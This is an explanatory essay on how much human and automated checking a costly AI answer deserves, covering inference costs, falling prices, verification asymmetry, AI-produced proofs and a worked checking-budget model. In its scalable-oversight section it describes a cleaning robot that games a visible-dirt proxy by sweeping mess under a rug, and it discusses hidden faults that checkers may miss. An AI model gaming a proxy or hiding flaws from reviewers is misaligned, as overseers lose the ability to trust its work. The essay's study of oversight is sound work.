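# How much to check an AI answer that costs thousands of dollars to produce

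## Answers that cost thousands of dollars, and what overseeing them means

Some AI systems now spend thousands of dollars of computation on a single answer, such as a mathematical proof, a proposed drug or an engineering design. Somebody has to decide whether to rely on that answer. Checking it takes the time of experts, who are scarce, but an undetected error can cost far more than producing and checking the answer. AI safety researchers treat this problem as part of scalable oversight, the search for methods that let people supervise AI work they could not fully check unaided. Auditors, journal referees and engineers have long faced similar decisions.

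### How one answer comes to cost so much

A language model produces text in tokens, units of about a word or less, and providers charge by the token. Running a trained model is called inference. A short reply costs very little, but the cost grows when the model writes a long chain of reasoning before its answer, because the customer pays for those tokens too. It also grows when an operator runs the same question many times in parallel and keeps one result, or sets up a team of agents. Agents are copies of a model that write programs, run them and hand parts of the job to subagents, each of which uses more tokens. On a hard problem, most of these attempts may fail, and a failed attempt costs about as much as a successful one.

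The scale of such spending became public in December 2024 with OpenAI's o3. The ARC Prize Foundation tested a preview of the model on ARC-AGI, a set of grid puzzles that people find easy but most AI systems at the time could not solve. *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (ARC Prize, 2024) reports results for 100 semi-private puzzles at two settings. With 6 samples (separate attempts) per puzzle, o3 scored 75.7% at $26 a puzzle. With 1,024 samples, it scored 87.5% at $4,560 a puzzle. Dividing the token counts by the samples gives about 56,000 tokens per attempt at both settings, so nearly all of the extra cost came from making more attempts rather than from longer reasoning within each one. The additional $453,000 bought about twelve more solved puzzles, at roughly $38,000 each. ARC Prize had paid people roughly $5 a task for the same kind of work. OpenAI's previous model, o1,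 had cost less than $4 a task, according to Landymore's *OpenAI's Latest AI Can Cost More Than $1,000 Per Query*, but its best score was only 32%.

ARC Prize could only guess how o3 worked. It suggested that the system searched through an enormous number of possible lines of reasoning, backtracking from many of them, while a second model scored the candidates. Reasoning in ordinary language cannot be run and tested like a computer program, so the scoring may go wrong on unfamiliar tasks. If this is right, part of the money already paid for a kind of checking, but an outsider should not take that checking on trust.

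Even the cost is uncertain, because estimates for the same run depend on which model's price is used. ARC Prize first estimated that the expensive setting cost about $3,000 a task, then raised the estimate to about $30,000 in the spring of 2025, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 model might be costlier to run than originally estimated*. OpenAI had not yet published a price for o3, so ARC Prize used the price of another model, o1-pro. The current figure of $4,560 uses the price of o3-pro, $80 per million tokens.

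The cost of failed attempts is even harder to account for. In mid-2026 OpenAI published ten results in mathematics and theoretical computer science, on problems where the main question had seen no progress for at least a decade. Willison (2026), in *1st August 2026*, understood the company to have spent under $2,000 on each result; other readers took that sum as the total for all ten. Willison also noted that OpenAI had not disclosed how many other problems it had spent the same amount on without finding a solution. If an attempt costs $2,000 and one in ten succeeds, each success costs $20,000 on average. This average excludes the cost of telling the successes from the failures.

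### Spending in 2026, and what a dollar buys

By 2026 heavy use of inference had become routine inside at least one leading laboratory. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that, as of mid-August, the median researcher in the company's research organization, ranked by use of coding agents, used more than $600 of inference a day, and the researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. These figures are based on the prices outside customers would pay, which may differ from what the computation costs OpenAI. They cover everything a person delegates in a day rather than a single answer, but a job that keeps either researcher's agents busy for a week easily passes $1,000.

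According to the same document, total agent runtime overtook human labor only in June. Two months later, the organization was running 3.1 eight-hour agent-workdays for every workday of human labor. At that ratio, a researcher who needed one hour to review three hours of agent work would have no time left for other work. People could not leave the agents alone either. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours had involved at least one human intervention.

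The price of a given level of AI performance is falling quickly. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026), who work with the research organization Epoch AI, tracked the lowest price of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. They found that it fell about 47% a quarter, or roughly 13-fold a year. For example, on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science, a version of o3 could score 75% in January 2025 for about 30 cents a question. Less than eighteen months later, another OpenAI model matched that score for $0.0004 a question.

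The price of a given level of performance falls fastest just after that level first appears, at a rate equivalent to 75-fold a year. Two years later, the rate has slowed to 4.7-fold a year. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies briefly charge a premium for a new ability until competition removes the premium. They warn that benchmarks are an imperfect proxy for real costs. The full report, Roodman's *The plunging price of thought* (2026), has detailed data from 2023 onward and coarser evidence for the two years before.

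If costs fall 13-fold a year, an answer that costs $5,000 today would cost about $385 in a year and $30 in two. If an organization sent every answer above $1,000 to an expert reviewer, this answer would no longer be reviewed within eight months, though a mistake in it would do as much harm as before. A dollar threshold therefore selects whichever tasks are at the frontier in a given year, and the tasks below it keep changing.

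Falling prices do not mean that expensive answers will disappear, because buyers keep paying large bills for new tasks even as old ones become nearly free. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* argues that although inference costs recur with every use, unlike training costs, the cost of reaching any fixed level of ability falls fast enough to ease the burden. But people move on to more capable models. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that the cost of a fixed level of ability falls 5-fold to 10-fold a year, and attributes much of the recent progress on benchmarks to the use of more costly models. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) tracked posted prices across 3,208 models and found a much slower decline, roughly a halving each year after adjusting for quality. The buyer's price per completed task had stopped falling altogether, because reasoning models' token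 use grew faster than token prices fell. Both findings can hold, because Zhu's index covers the whole market, while Roodman and Bye follow the cheapest model that reaches a fixed score.

### Five terms and one example

Suppose a freight company wants a new timetable for its trucks. An AI system makes thirty attempts at $100 each, and the company keeps one. The *generation cost* is the total cost of producing an answer, including failed attempts, which here is $3,000.

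An experienced planner can check the timetable in two days for $1,500. That $1,500 is the *checking cost*, the price of finding out, to a stated confidence, whether an answer is right. If the timetable sends one truck to two places in some busy week and the company adopts it, late deliveries and lost contracts will cost $200,000. That $200,000 is the *stakes*, the loss from accepting a wrong answer and acting on it.

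The planner overlooks the fault in 10% of faulty timetables, so her *miss rate*, or chance of passing a wrong answer, is 10%. She also rejects 5% of sound timetables because something in them looks odd, so her *false alarm rate*, or chance of rejecting a right answer, is 5%.

Suppose one timetable in five is faulty. Out of 1,000 timetables, the planner would pass 20 of the 200 faulty ones and reject 40 of the 800 sound ones. The company would adopt 780, of which 20, or 2.6%, would be faulty. The share of wrong answers among the accepted ones depends as much on how many were wrong to begin with as on the miss rate. Readers often mistake a miss rate of 10% for a claim that 10% of accepted answers are wrong.

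Without a check, the company loses an average of $40,000 for every timetable it adopts. With the check, the average loss falls to $4,000 for every timetable the planner examines, so $1,500 of her time prevents $36,000 in expected losses. Rejections add an average cost of $660 per timetable examined, because the planner turns down 220 in every 1,000, rightly or wrongly, and each one needs a replacement run.

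If the generation cost doubles and nothing else changes, the $660 becomes $1,320 and the check is worth slightly less. If the stakes double instead, the damage the check prevents rises to $72,000. But the example keeps the share of faulty timetables fixed at one in five, and more computation might well raise or lower that share.

### What oversight is for

The most familiar purpose of oversight is to decide whether to act on an answer, as the freight company's planner does. Similarly, OpenAI says its own researchers still judge which results to pursue and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system. Oversight also supplies feedback in training, where a judgment about one answer shapes the model's later answers.

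For both purposes, there is too little human attention to check everything. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) assumes, for the sake of argument, that people with better tools can always work out whether a given AI action is acceptable. Checking every action this way would still cost too much in training, and even more after deployment. Limited checking would probably keep the system safe in the average case but still allow rare failures that do serious harm. A cheaper AI judge can cover far more cases, but it will be less accurate than people using those tools and usually less capable than the system it reviews.

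This form of the problem entered the research literature in 2016 with *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues), which sorted the causes of accidents by where a designer's work goes wrong. In one class, the designer knows what the system should achieve, or can at least find out by asking a person, but the objective is "too expensive to evaluate frequently". The paper's example is an office-cleaning robot that should throw away stray candy wrappers but put aside stray cellphones. The robot could ask people whether they had lost anything, but it couldn't ask about every object on the floor.

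The ideal measure of the robot's work would be how satisfied its user felt after inspecting the office for several hours. No one can do that after each of many thousands of training runs, so designers use proxies that are quick to check, such as visible dirt. A robot that maximizes a proxy may learn to sweep the mess under a rug. Amodei and colleagues proposed a framework called *semi-supervised reinforcement learning*. Reinforcement learning trains a system by rewarding what it does. In this version, the system sees its reward on only a small fraction of occasions, though its final grade depends on all of them. It has to learn which proxies predict the true evaluation and when they stop doing so. In the variant the researchers found most interesting, the system can also request an evaluation when it would learn the most from one. Hiding the mess then becomes a poor strategy, since it breaks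 the link between the proxy and the reward that counts.

The term "scalable oversight" has since widened. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) defined it as supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. Their experiment used questions that specialists could answer but that neither unaided laypeople nor the model could answer well. Laypeople who discussed the questions with the unreliable model did substantially better than either alone. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) also addresses tasks too complex for people to understand and verify directly. The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) names cost and complexity as the two sources of the problem. They call for different remedies. More money can pay for extra hours from a planner who understands timetables, but a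 proof that no living specialist can follow needs a different kind of check.

Careful checking is also easier to justify for an answer that costs thousands of dollars than it was in the 2016 setting. The cleaning robot produced too many cheap episodes for anyone to evaluate each one carefully. When a timetable costs $3,000 to produce, two days of a planner's time to check it seems like an ordinary expense.

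### What checking should grow with

There are three arguments for checking an answer more when it took more computation to produce. Expensive answers often come from hard problems, which have more steps to get wrong and fewer people who can spot a mistake. A run that tries a thousand candidates also has more chances to produce a wrong answer that looks right. And a rule based on spending is easy to apply, because the amount spent is already known, while the stakes and the chance of error have to be estimated.

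Solving each puzzle with o3 cost $4,560, but the answers needed almost no checking because ARC Prize could grade them against known solutions and nobody was going to act on the results. A chemistry answer that costs a small fraction of a cent could lead someone to mix the wrong reagents. The stakes are therefore a better guide to how much to check than the cost of the answer, but it also matters how likely the answer is to be wrong and whether the available check can find the likely errors. A doubtful answer with moderate stakes may need more checking than a high-stakes answer that is almost certainly right. The case for tying checks to computation depends on whether a checker can learn something about the chance of error from the amount spent that they could not learn more directly.

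## Comparing the cost of checking with the cost of producing

The freight company's planner charged $1,500 to check a timetable that cost $3,000 to produce, a ratio of one half. For other answers the ratio can be a tiny fraction or in the thousands. A buyer can usually estimate it before ordering an answer, because it depends mainly on what counts as a right answer and what evidence comes with it. Arithmetic is the clearest example, since anyone can count the steps needed to produce an answer and to check it.

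### A check that is provably cheaper

A matrix is a table of numbers. Multiplying two matrices, A and B, gives a third. Each entry in the third combines a row of A with a column of B. If A and B both have 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, the product has a million entries. The textbook method needs 1,000 multiplications for each entry, or a billion in all.

Suppose someone supplies a matrix C and says that it is the product of A and B. Raskhodnikova (2022), in *Randomness in Computing*, notes that the fastest known way to be certain is to do the whole multiplication again. In the 1970s the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds found a far cheaper test for anyone who can accept a small chance of error:

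1. Toss a coin 1,000 times to make a list, r, of zeros and ones.
2. Multiply B by r, which gives a new list of 1,000 numbers.
3. Multiply A by that new list.
4. Multiply C by r.
5. Accept C if the lists from steps 3 and 4 agree at every position. Otherwise reject it.

Steps 2, 3 and 4 each combine a table of a million entries with a single list, so each takes a million multiplications. One round takes three million multiplications, or 0.3% of the billion needed to redo the work.

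A correct C always passes, because multiplying by B and then by A has the same effect as multiplying by their product, so the false alarm rate is zero. For a wrong C, the University of Washington lecture *randomized algorithms* gives a short proof that the miss rate is at most one half. Let D be the difference between the true product and C. If C is wrong, D has a nonzero entry, say in row i and column j. C passes only if D multiplied by r gives zero at every position, including position i. The number at position i is a sum that includes the nonzero entry times the jth coin toss. Whatever the other 999 tosses were, at most one of the two possible values of the jth toss can make that sum zero, so a wrong C passes at most half the time.

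Fresh tosses in each round cut the miss rate by at least half again, so after k rounds it is at most 1/2^k.

| Rounds (k) | Multiplications | Share of the cost of redoing the work | Miss rate, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 million | 0.3% | 1 in 2 |
| 10 | 30 million | 3% | 1 in 1,024 |
| 20 | 60 million | 6% | 1 in 1,048,576 |
| 100 | 300 million | 30% | about 1 in 10^30 |

Going beyond a hundred rounds has no practical benefit. The lecture notes *INF 554 Lecture 1* (2014) point out that cosmic rays cause computer errors more often than a hundred-round test would miss a wrong product.

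One round of Freivalds' test finds a single wrong entry half the time because it combines all the entries. Recomputing 3,000 of the million entries would take the same three million multiplications but find the error only 0.3% of the time.

How much the test saves also depends on how efficient the multiplication method is. The textbook method takes n³ multiplications for matrices with n rows and columns, and cleverer methods take fewer. Many researchers expected the exponent to come down almost to 2, which would have made multiplying nearly as fast as checking. *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026) explains a method that brings it down to 9/4. In November OpenAI released a claimed proof that no method can do better, but *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) reports that a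 computer has checked only part of it. If the whole proof holds, checking will always take less computation than multiplying for large enough matrices. But the margin is narrower than the textbook method suggests. For n = 1,000, ignoring constant factors, n^(9/4) is about 5.6 million, while n² is one million. Similarly, if an AI system makes a thousand attempts where ten would do, the waste makes any check look cheap by comparison.

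### What the class NP does and does not promise

People who expect checking to be easy often have in mind the class of problems called NP. It contains the yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a certificate, which is evidence that a program can check in a number of steps no greater than some fixed power of the question's length. Factoring is a familiar example. Given only the product of two 1,000-digit primes, finding the primes is practically impossible, but checking a proposed pair takes a split second. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (2024) adds that the security of the internet depends on this gap.

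The promise covers only "yes" answers. Suppose the freight company asks whether forty trucks can serve all its customers. A working timetable for forty trucks proves that they can, and the planner can check it line by line. If the true answer is no, nobody knows a general way to prove it with short evidence. The claim that a timetable is the cheapest possible has the same problem, because it means no cheaper one exists. The planner can confirm that a timetable works with a small fraction of the work needed to confirm that it is the cheapest.

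Membership in NP also doesn't guarantee that finding an answer is hard. The hardest problems in NP are hard to solve if P and NP are different, which most computer scientists believe but nobody has proved. And a "fixed power" of the question's length may still be a very large number of steps. For most buyers, the more important limit is that many questions fall outside NP altogether. For example, no certificate that a program could check will settle whether a new drug helps patients.

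### Is checking easier in general?

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, AI researcher Jason Wei gives examples of tasks that are much easier to check than to do. A sudoku takes a long time to solve but only a moment to check. A team of engineers needs years to write the code behind a site like Instagram, but any layperson can quickly see whether the site works. Wei's "verifier's law" is that the easier a task is to check, the easier it is to train an AI system to do it. The best tasks for this are ones where everyone agrees on what a good answer is, and where the check takes seconds, runs on many answers at once, tracks quality closely and can rank the answers. Google's AlphaEvolve, which proposes solutions and tests them automatically, handles such tasks, including finding the smallest hexagon that will hold eleven smaller ones.

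Wei thinks checking sometimes takes as much work as producing, or more. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes as much work as adding them, and fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it. Proposing that people eat only bison and broccoli takes one sentence, but finding out whether the diet is good for them would take years.

The difficulty of checking depends heavily on the property in question. In the Instagram example, a layperson can see that the photographs load, but it takes a specialist to check whether an attacker could steal the passwords, and even the specialist may miss something.

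Wei also points out that preparation can make a check cheaper. An answer key makes a competition problem trivial to grade, and a good set of tests saves reading a program line by line. Preparation saves the most when it can be used to check many answers. If the planner writes tests for a timetable that nobody will order again, all the hours spent writing them count toward the cost of checking that one answer. If AI systems improve first at tasks that are cheap to check, as the law implies, buyers will base their expectations about checking on those tasks and then budget too little for tasks that are harder to check.

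John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, rejects the general claim that checking is easier than producing. He argues that the intuition comes from NP, a class of problems defined by having solutions that are easy to check, so the reasoning is circular. His counterexample is writing a program that eventually stops. Anyone can do this, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can correctly decide, for every program it is given, whether that program will stop.

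Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, replied that buyers rarely have to judge arbitrary cases. If someone asks for a program that stops and receives one whose behavior depends on an unsolved problem in logic, they can send it back and ask for a simpler one. People find it easier to review a paper than to write one, and investigators catch many frauds with far less effort than it took to commit them.

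Wentworth answered that these examples work because nobody expects the checker to catch everything. A referee who had to find every error in a paper would have a much harder job. Security is harder still, because a program must withstand every possible attack and an opponent may have hidden a weakness. Christiano granted that writing a secure program is easier than establishing that an arbitrary one is secure. But a second AI system could point out specific weaknesses, which others can usually confirm quickly.

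A confirmed flaw settles that an answer is wrong, so the disagreement is about what to conclude when nobody has pointed one out. A failed search does not prove that the answer is right. Wentworth added that people would not notice the flaws that are hardest to recognize, so the lack of known examples is weak evidence that such flaws are rare. Christiano preferred to measure, since researchers can look for flaws that take one, ten or a hundred hours to recognize. He had looked at some entries to a contest for programs with deliberately hidden faults, and found the faults easy for laypeople to recognize once someone explained the trick. That is encouraging, but contest entries are shorter than a large AI-written program.

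Wentworth is right that a bare answer can be harder to check than to produce. Suppose a producer multiplies the two 1,000-digit primes and hands over only the product, saying that it has exactly two prime factors. Producing this answer took a moment, but checking it is practically impossible. If the producer hands over the primes as well, the check becomes quick. A buyer can often insist on such evidence, as Christiano says, but some answers, such as a diet, have no evidence that can be checked this way.

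In a later post, *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth explains that whether people can delegate difficult work at all depends on who is right in this disagreement. If checking is generally easy, delegation is viable. That is a stronger claim than that checking is easier than producing, and the difference matters to a buyer because a check that costs a tenth as much as a $5 million answer still costs $500,000.

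### What AI mathematics has cost to produce and to check

Some of the best figures come from mathematics, because AI laboratories have reported on both producing proofs and checking them. The check is formalization, which means rewriting a proof in a language such as Lean so that a computer can check every step. People still have to confirm that the formal statement has the same meaning as the original question.

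The largest documented run concerned the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. One of the seven Millennium Prize problems is whether a smooth flow can break down, with its speed growing without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports a proof that it can. Different groups of agents worked on different versions of the question, and the group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents running at once. The work took 88 hours and about 130 billion output tokens. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, a less capable model than the one that found the proof, then formalized the proof in 17 hours.

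Checking took about a fifth as long as producing, but the ratio of their costs is much less certain. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (Binder, 2026) estimates that solving the problem cost $2.7 million. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026) calculates that the 300 billion tokens OpenAI used on all the problems it tried that week would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public price. At that price, the 130 billion tokens used for Navier–Stokes would cost $6.5 million. The only figure for the formalization is a guess of $1 million to $2 million, which a reader posted under the article *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*. These figures put the cost of checking anywhere from 0.15 to about 0.75 times the cost of producing.

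The article compares the formalization with human labor, using a 2005 rule of thumb that allowed forty hours to formalize one page of an undergraduate textbook. If a page of research takes twenty times as long, OpenAI's 166-page proof would have taken 132,800 person-hours. OpenAI took 17 hours, so the article concludes that the cost fell by four orders of magnitude. But the 17 hours are elapsed time and don't account for how much computation was running. The reader who guessed $1 million to $2 million equated that to about 10,000 hours of a mathematician's pay, which would make the saving roughly thirteen-fold.

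More typical problems cost far less. Binder estimates that the computation cost an average of $110 for a successful solution to an open problem, based on nine problems, and $940 for formalizing a solution, based on 49. At the same price per operation, the nine solutions ranged from about $7 to about $330 and the 49 formalizations from about $10 to about $8,000. Binder calls the estimates highly uncertain because laboratories release little of the relevant information. The two averages also cover different sets of problems, so the resulting estimate that formalizing costs 8.5 times as much as solving is only rough.

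That ratio leaves out failed attempts, which belong in the generation cost. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) examines OpenAI's release in October 2026 of 722 papers on 372 problems, out of about 4,000 problems the company had given its model. It puts the computation for each result at very roughly $100 to $1,000, a range that includes Binder's average. If each failed attempt cost as much as a successful one, the generation cost per problem solved was almost eleven times the cost of a single success. At Binder's $110, that is about $1,200 per problem solved, which makes checking slightly cheaper than producing. A buyer who has seen only the successes can easily conclude, wrongly, that checking costs more.

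Estimates of checking costs also go out of date. *Formalize everything, now!* (Asher, 2026) reports that in 2024 the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had just received about £934,000 over five years to formalize the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. He planned to assume the results mathematicians had established by the 1980s rather than formalize them too. In September 2026 an AI system from Anthropic formalized the theorem.

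Some mathematicians and computer scientists mean more by checking than a formal proof can supply. In *The Industrialization of Noise*, DeMillo and Lipton (2026) argue that a theorem earns belief only after people have read it, criticized it and absorbed it into their own work. They warn that proofs will be produced faster than people can do this. This standard is too strict for a buyer who only needs to know whether a statement is true. But a mathematician who wants to build on the ideas in a proof still has to read it, and automated checking does not reduce that work.

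### When producing gets cheaper and checking does not

Catalini, Hui and Wu's working paper *Some Simple Economics of AGI* examines the economic effects of limited human attention. As MIT Sloan's *In tomorrow's AI economy, what's the role of humans?* (2026) explains it, the cost of automated work is falling steeply, while the cost of human checking barely changes because biology limits how fast people can read and judge. This gives each firm a reason to use AI agents that score well on visible measures, such as speed, and to skip the human check, since the firm keeps the savings while others bear part of the risk.

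If prices fall at the yearly rate that Roodman and Bye measured, the freight company's $3,000 timetable will cost about $230 in a year, while the planner will still charge $1,500 to check it. The ratio of checking cost to production cost will have risen from 0.5 to 6.5. The check will look extravagant to a manager, although it will prevent the same loss as before.

*Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* (Ma, 2026) describes a similar change in science. Writing a plausible paper used to take so much skill and time that the effort itself kept many bad papers out. AI has weakened that filter without making papers much easier to check. Each reader who wants to rely on a paper still has to reconstruct its argument. Ma proposes that authors also record their claims, evidence and assumptions as a linked chart, so that readers can inspect one part at a time. This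 is more work for the author but saves work for everyone who checks the paper later.

These arguments hold best where a check needs human judgment. Machines can sometimes take over most of a check, as the falling cost of formalization shows, and then the costs of checking and producing fall together. Experiments on living things are harder to speed up, because adding agents can make a database search faster but can't make cells in a laboratory grow faster. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that about 950 of its Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found an enzyme system resembling CRISPR, a bacterial defense that biologists have adapted to edit genes. The system's function was still unknown in early October, according to CNN's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*.

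When checking costs more than producing, it also limits how much a project can discover. *NOVA* (Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard, 2026) models a system that generates candidates, checks them and learns from those that pass. If it checks every candidate, the number it can afford is the budget divided by the combined cost of generating and checking one. With a budget of $100,000 and, purely for illustration, Binder's averages of $110 for generation and $940 for checking, the project can afford 95 candidates. It could afford 106 if generation were free, or 172 if checking cost half as much.

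A project can also generate many candidates and check only the most promising. Avestimehr and colleagues show that no single formula always gives the best split of the budget between generating and checking. That split depends on how well a cheap first ranking places the right answers near the top. If the ranking is no better than chance, generating more candidates than the project can check wastes money.

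### Estimating the ratio in advance

Before the freight company orders its next timetable, it should write down what the timetable has to achieve, because confirming that no truck is in two places at once takes much less work than confirming that no cheaper timetable exists. It should also require the AI system to provide anything that makes checking easier, such as a list of every truck's position hour by hour. The planner can then check one old timetable and record her hours, so that the company can estimate the price of a check from experience. If the new timetable is longer than the old one, the company should allow for the cost of checking to grow faster than the timetable's length, since a change on one route can affect many others.

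The total cost of checking depends as much on the number of candidates as on the price of each check. If all thirty attempts look plausible and the planner must examine every one, she charges $45,000, or fifteen times the generation cost. If a simple program first removes the timetables with obvious clashes and leaves three, she charges $4,500, or 1.5 times the generation cost.

Finally, the company needs to consider whether the check will finish before the decision is due, because a check that ends after the trucks have left cannot prevent the loss.

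| Checking is... | Example | What producing took | What checking takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly free | The two prime factors of a 2,000-digit number | More computation than anyone has, unless the producer chose the primes | A split second |
| Comparable in cost | OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof | $2.7 million to $6.5 million | Perhaps $1 million to $2 million to formalize, plus expert time to check the formal statement |
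| Far dearer | A claim that eating only bison and broccoli improves health | One sentence | Years of studies |
| Impossible before the decision is due | The function of the CRISPR-like system, for an investor who had to decide in September 2026 | 21 hours with about 950 agents | Laboratory work that had not given an answer by early October |

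## Deciding how much to spend on checking one answer

Each extra hour of expert checking lowers the chance of accepting a wrong answer, but usually by less than the hour before. The buyer should stop when another dollar of checking would prevent less than a dollar of expected loss.

### An illustrative budget rule

The numbers in this illustrative model are invented. Suppose the freight company pays $5,000 for an AI system to redesign its whole delivery network. The plan has a 20% chance (p) of being wrong, and adopting a wrong plan would cost the company $1 million (L). The company can hire experts to look for faults, and each $1,000 of their time halves the miss rate, which is the chance that a wrong plan goes undetected. Spending v dollars cuts the miss rate to e^(−kv), where k measures how quickly spending lowers it. Here k is ln 2 ÷ 1,000, or about 0.00069 per dollar.

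The company wants to minimize the cost of checking plus the expected loss from errors that the experts miss:

total cost = v + pL·e^(−kv)

Without a check, the expected loss is $200,000. The first $1,000 of expert time removes half of it, and the next $1,000 removes half of what is left. After $6,000, the expected loss is $3,125, so another $1,000 prevents about $1,560 and is worth buying. The $1,000 after that would prevent only about $780. To find the exact stopping point, set the derivative of the total cost, 1 − kpL·e^(−kv), to zero. This gives the best budget:

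v* = ln(kpL) / k

For the network plan, v* is about $7,100.

| Spent on checking | Miss rate | Expected loss from missed errors | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 100% | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| $3,000 | 12.5% | $25,000 | $28,000 |
| $7,100 | 0.7% | $1,500 | $8,600 |
| $11,000 | 0.05% | $100 | $11,100 |

Spending about $4,000 too little costs the company $19,400 more than the best budget would. Spending about $4,000 too much costs only $2,500 more.

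The formula applies when kpL is greater than 1, which here means an expected loss above about $1,440. Below that, even the first dollar of checking prevents less than a dollar of loss, and the company should accept the plan unchecked. With a 20% chance of error, this is the case when a wrong plan would lose the company less than about $7,200.

If the stakes rise from $1 million to $10 million, the best budget rises by only about $3,300, to $10,400. The best miss rate is then a tenth as high, and the company can reach it with a little over three more halvings. Increasing the chance of error from 2% to 20% also adds $3,300 to the best budget.

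Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, derives essentially the same rule for a worker who checks AI drafts, measuring costs in minutes. The mathematics comes from search theory, which B. O. Koopman developed for the US Navy in the 1940s. Lijo also points out that, as long as checking is worthwhile, the chance that a wrong answer gets through does not depend on how reliable the AI system is. For the network plan it is about 0.14%, whether p is 20% or 2%. A more reliable system saves the company checking time, but it reduces the errors that get through only once it is so reliable that checking is no longer worthwhile.

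### When the generation cost matters

The cost of generating the answer does not appear in the formula because it adds the same amount to the total however much the company spends on checking. If the plan had cost $50,000 instead of $5,000, with the same chance of error and the same stakes, the company should still spend $7,100 on checking it.

The generation cost does matter when the company has to replace a rejected plan. In Lijo's version of the model, catching an error saves the stakes minus the cost of the repair. If a replacement plan costs $50,000, each caught error saves $950,000 instead of $1 million, and the best checking budget falls by only about $74. But one plan in five is faulty and the experts catch nearly all of those, so replacing each rejected plan once adds about $10,000 to the average cost of a plan.

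A company may also keep ordering answers until one passes the check. The expected number of attempts is then one divided by the share that the check accepts, according to *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026). The planner who checked timetables accepted 78% of them, so each adopted timetable takes about 1.28 attempts on average, and the company pays for generation and checking on every attempt.

False alarms can also waste a costly answer. Suppose every $1,000 of checking carries a 1% chance that an expert wrongly objects to a sound plan. Four plans in five are sound, so each $1,000 of checking wastes on average about $40 in discarded plans if a plan costs $5,000, or $400 if it costs $50,000. At the higher price, these false alarms lower the best checking budget by roughly $500. Confirming an objection is usually quick, so the company would do better to have someone do that before discarding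 a $50,000 plan.

In both cases, a higher generation cost slightly weakens the case for checking. The cost can still help a reviewer estimate the stakes, because people use more computation on questions that matter more to them. A reviewer who knows nothing else about a $50,000 answer can reasonably guess that the stakes are high, but could also ask the buyer what would happen if the answer were wrong. The cost may also help the reviewer estimate p, the chance of error, because searching through many candidates changes it.

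### Testing a fixed share of the compute bill

A manager may prefer a simpler rule, such as spending 20% of the generation cost on checking. Applied to the network plan, with p and L unchanged, the rule gives these results:

| Generation cost | Checking budget at 20% | Checking plus expected loss | The same total at the best budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | $1,000 | $101,000 | $8,600 |
| $50,000 | $10,000 | $10,200 | $8,600 |
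| $500,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 | $8,600 |

The rule does well at $50,000 by luck, and it does worse as computation gets cheaper. If prices fell 13-fold, it would allow only $770 for checking the same plan, and checking plus expected loss would total about $118,000.

No fixed share of the generation cost works as a checking budget, even if stakes rise in proportion to that cost. If the stakes are always 200 times the generation cost, the best checking budget is $7,100 for a $5,000 answer, $10,400 for a $50,000 answer and $13,800 for a $500,000 answer. As a share of the generation cost, it falls from 142% to 21% to under 3%.

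Spending a fixed share of the generation cost on checking is correct if the cost of halving the miss rate also rises in proportion to the generation cost. This could happen if a proof ten times as long costs ten times as much to write and to read. But much of the spending on expensive answers goes to attempts that nobody will read, such as o3's extra attempts at each ARC-AGI puzzle.

Avestimehr and colleagues also consider a project that tries to minimize its cost per reliable discovery, including the cost of generation. Every wrong result it accepts counts against a right one, so wrong results do more harm when discoveries are expensive to produce. If doubling the checking effort halves the number of wrong results accepted, and checking costs much less than generating, then under their formula the best amount of checking grows with the square root of the generation cost. If generation cost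 rises tenfold, the project should do about three times as much checking, so checking should still take a smaller share of the budget.

### Where the model breaks down

The small effect of the stakes depends on assuming that every $1,000 halves the miss rate. If the first $1,000 instead only pays for the experts to learn the plan, and after that the miss rate halves each time total spending doubles, the best budget for the network plan is about $14,100. Raising the stakes to $10 million increases it to about $44,700. Lijo tried other curves and also found that the logarithmic rule failed. A company that checks many similar plans should therefore record how many faults each extra day of work finds.

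The miss rate may also stop falling before it reaches zero. If 5% of faulty plans contain a fault that none of the available experts would recognize, an expected loss of $10,000 remains however many of those experts the company hires. The best budget for their time hardly changes, but a different kind of check that caught those faults, such as a trial in one region, would be worth up to $10,000. Checks by AI models can have the same problem. In a simulation described in *A Model-Conditional Audit of Decision-Valid Quotienting for Repeated LLM Verifiers* (2026), repeating calls to an AI checker had no benefit when the calls shared all their errors.

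Repeated checks can help less than expected, even when each check has some chance of catching every fault. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* shows that the share of wrong answers among those accepted need not fall by a constant factor with each check if some wrong answers are harder to spot than others. Suppose half of all faults are obvious and a check misses them 10% of the time, while the other half are subtle and a check misses them 90% of the time. One check misses 50% of faults overall. Ten checks would miss 0.1% if each one halved the miss rate, but they actually miss about 17%, nearly all of them subtle.

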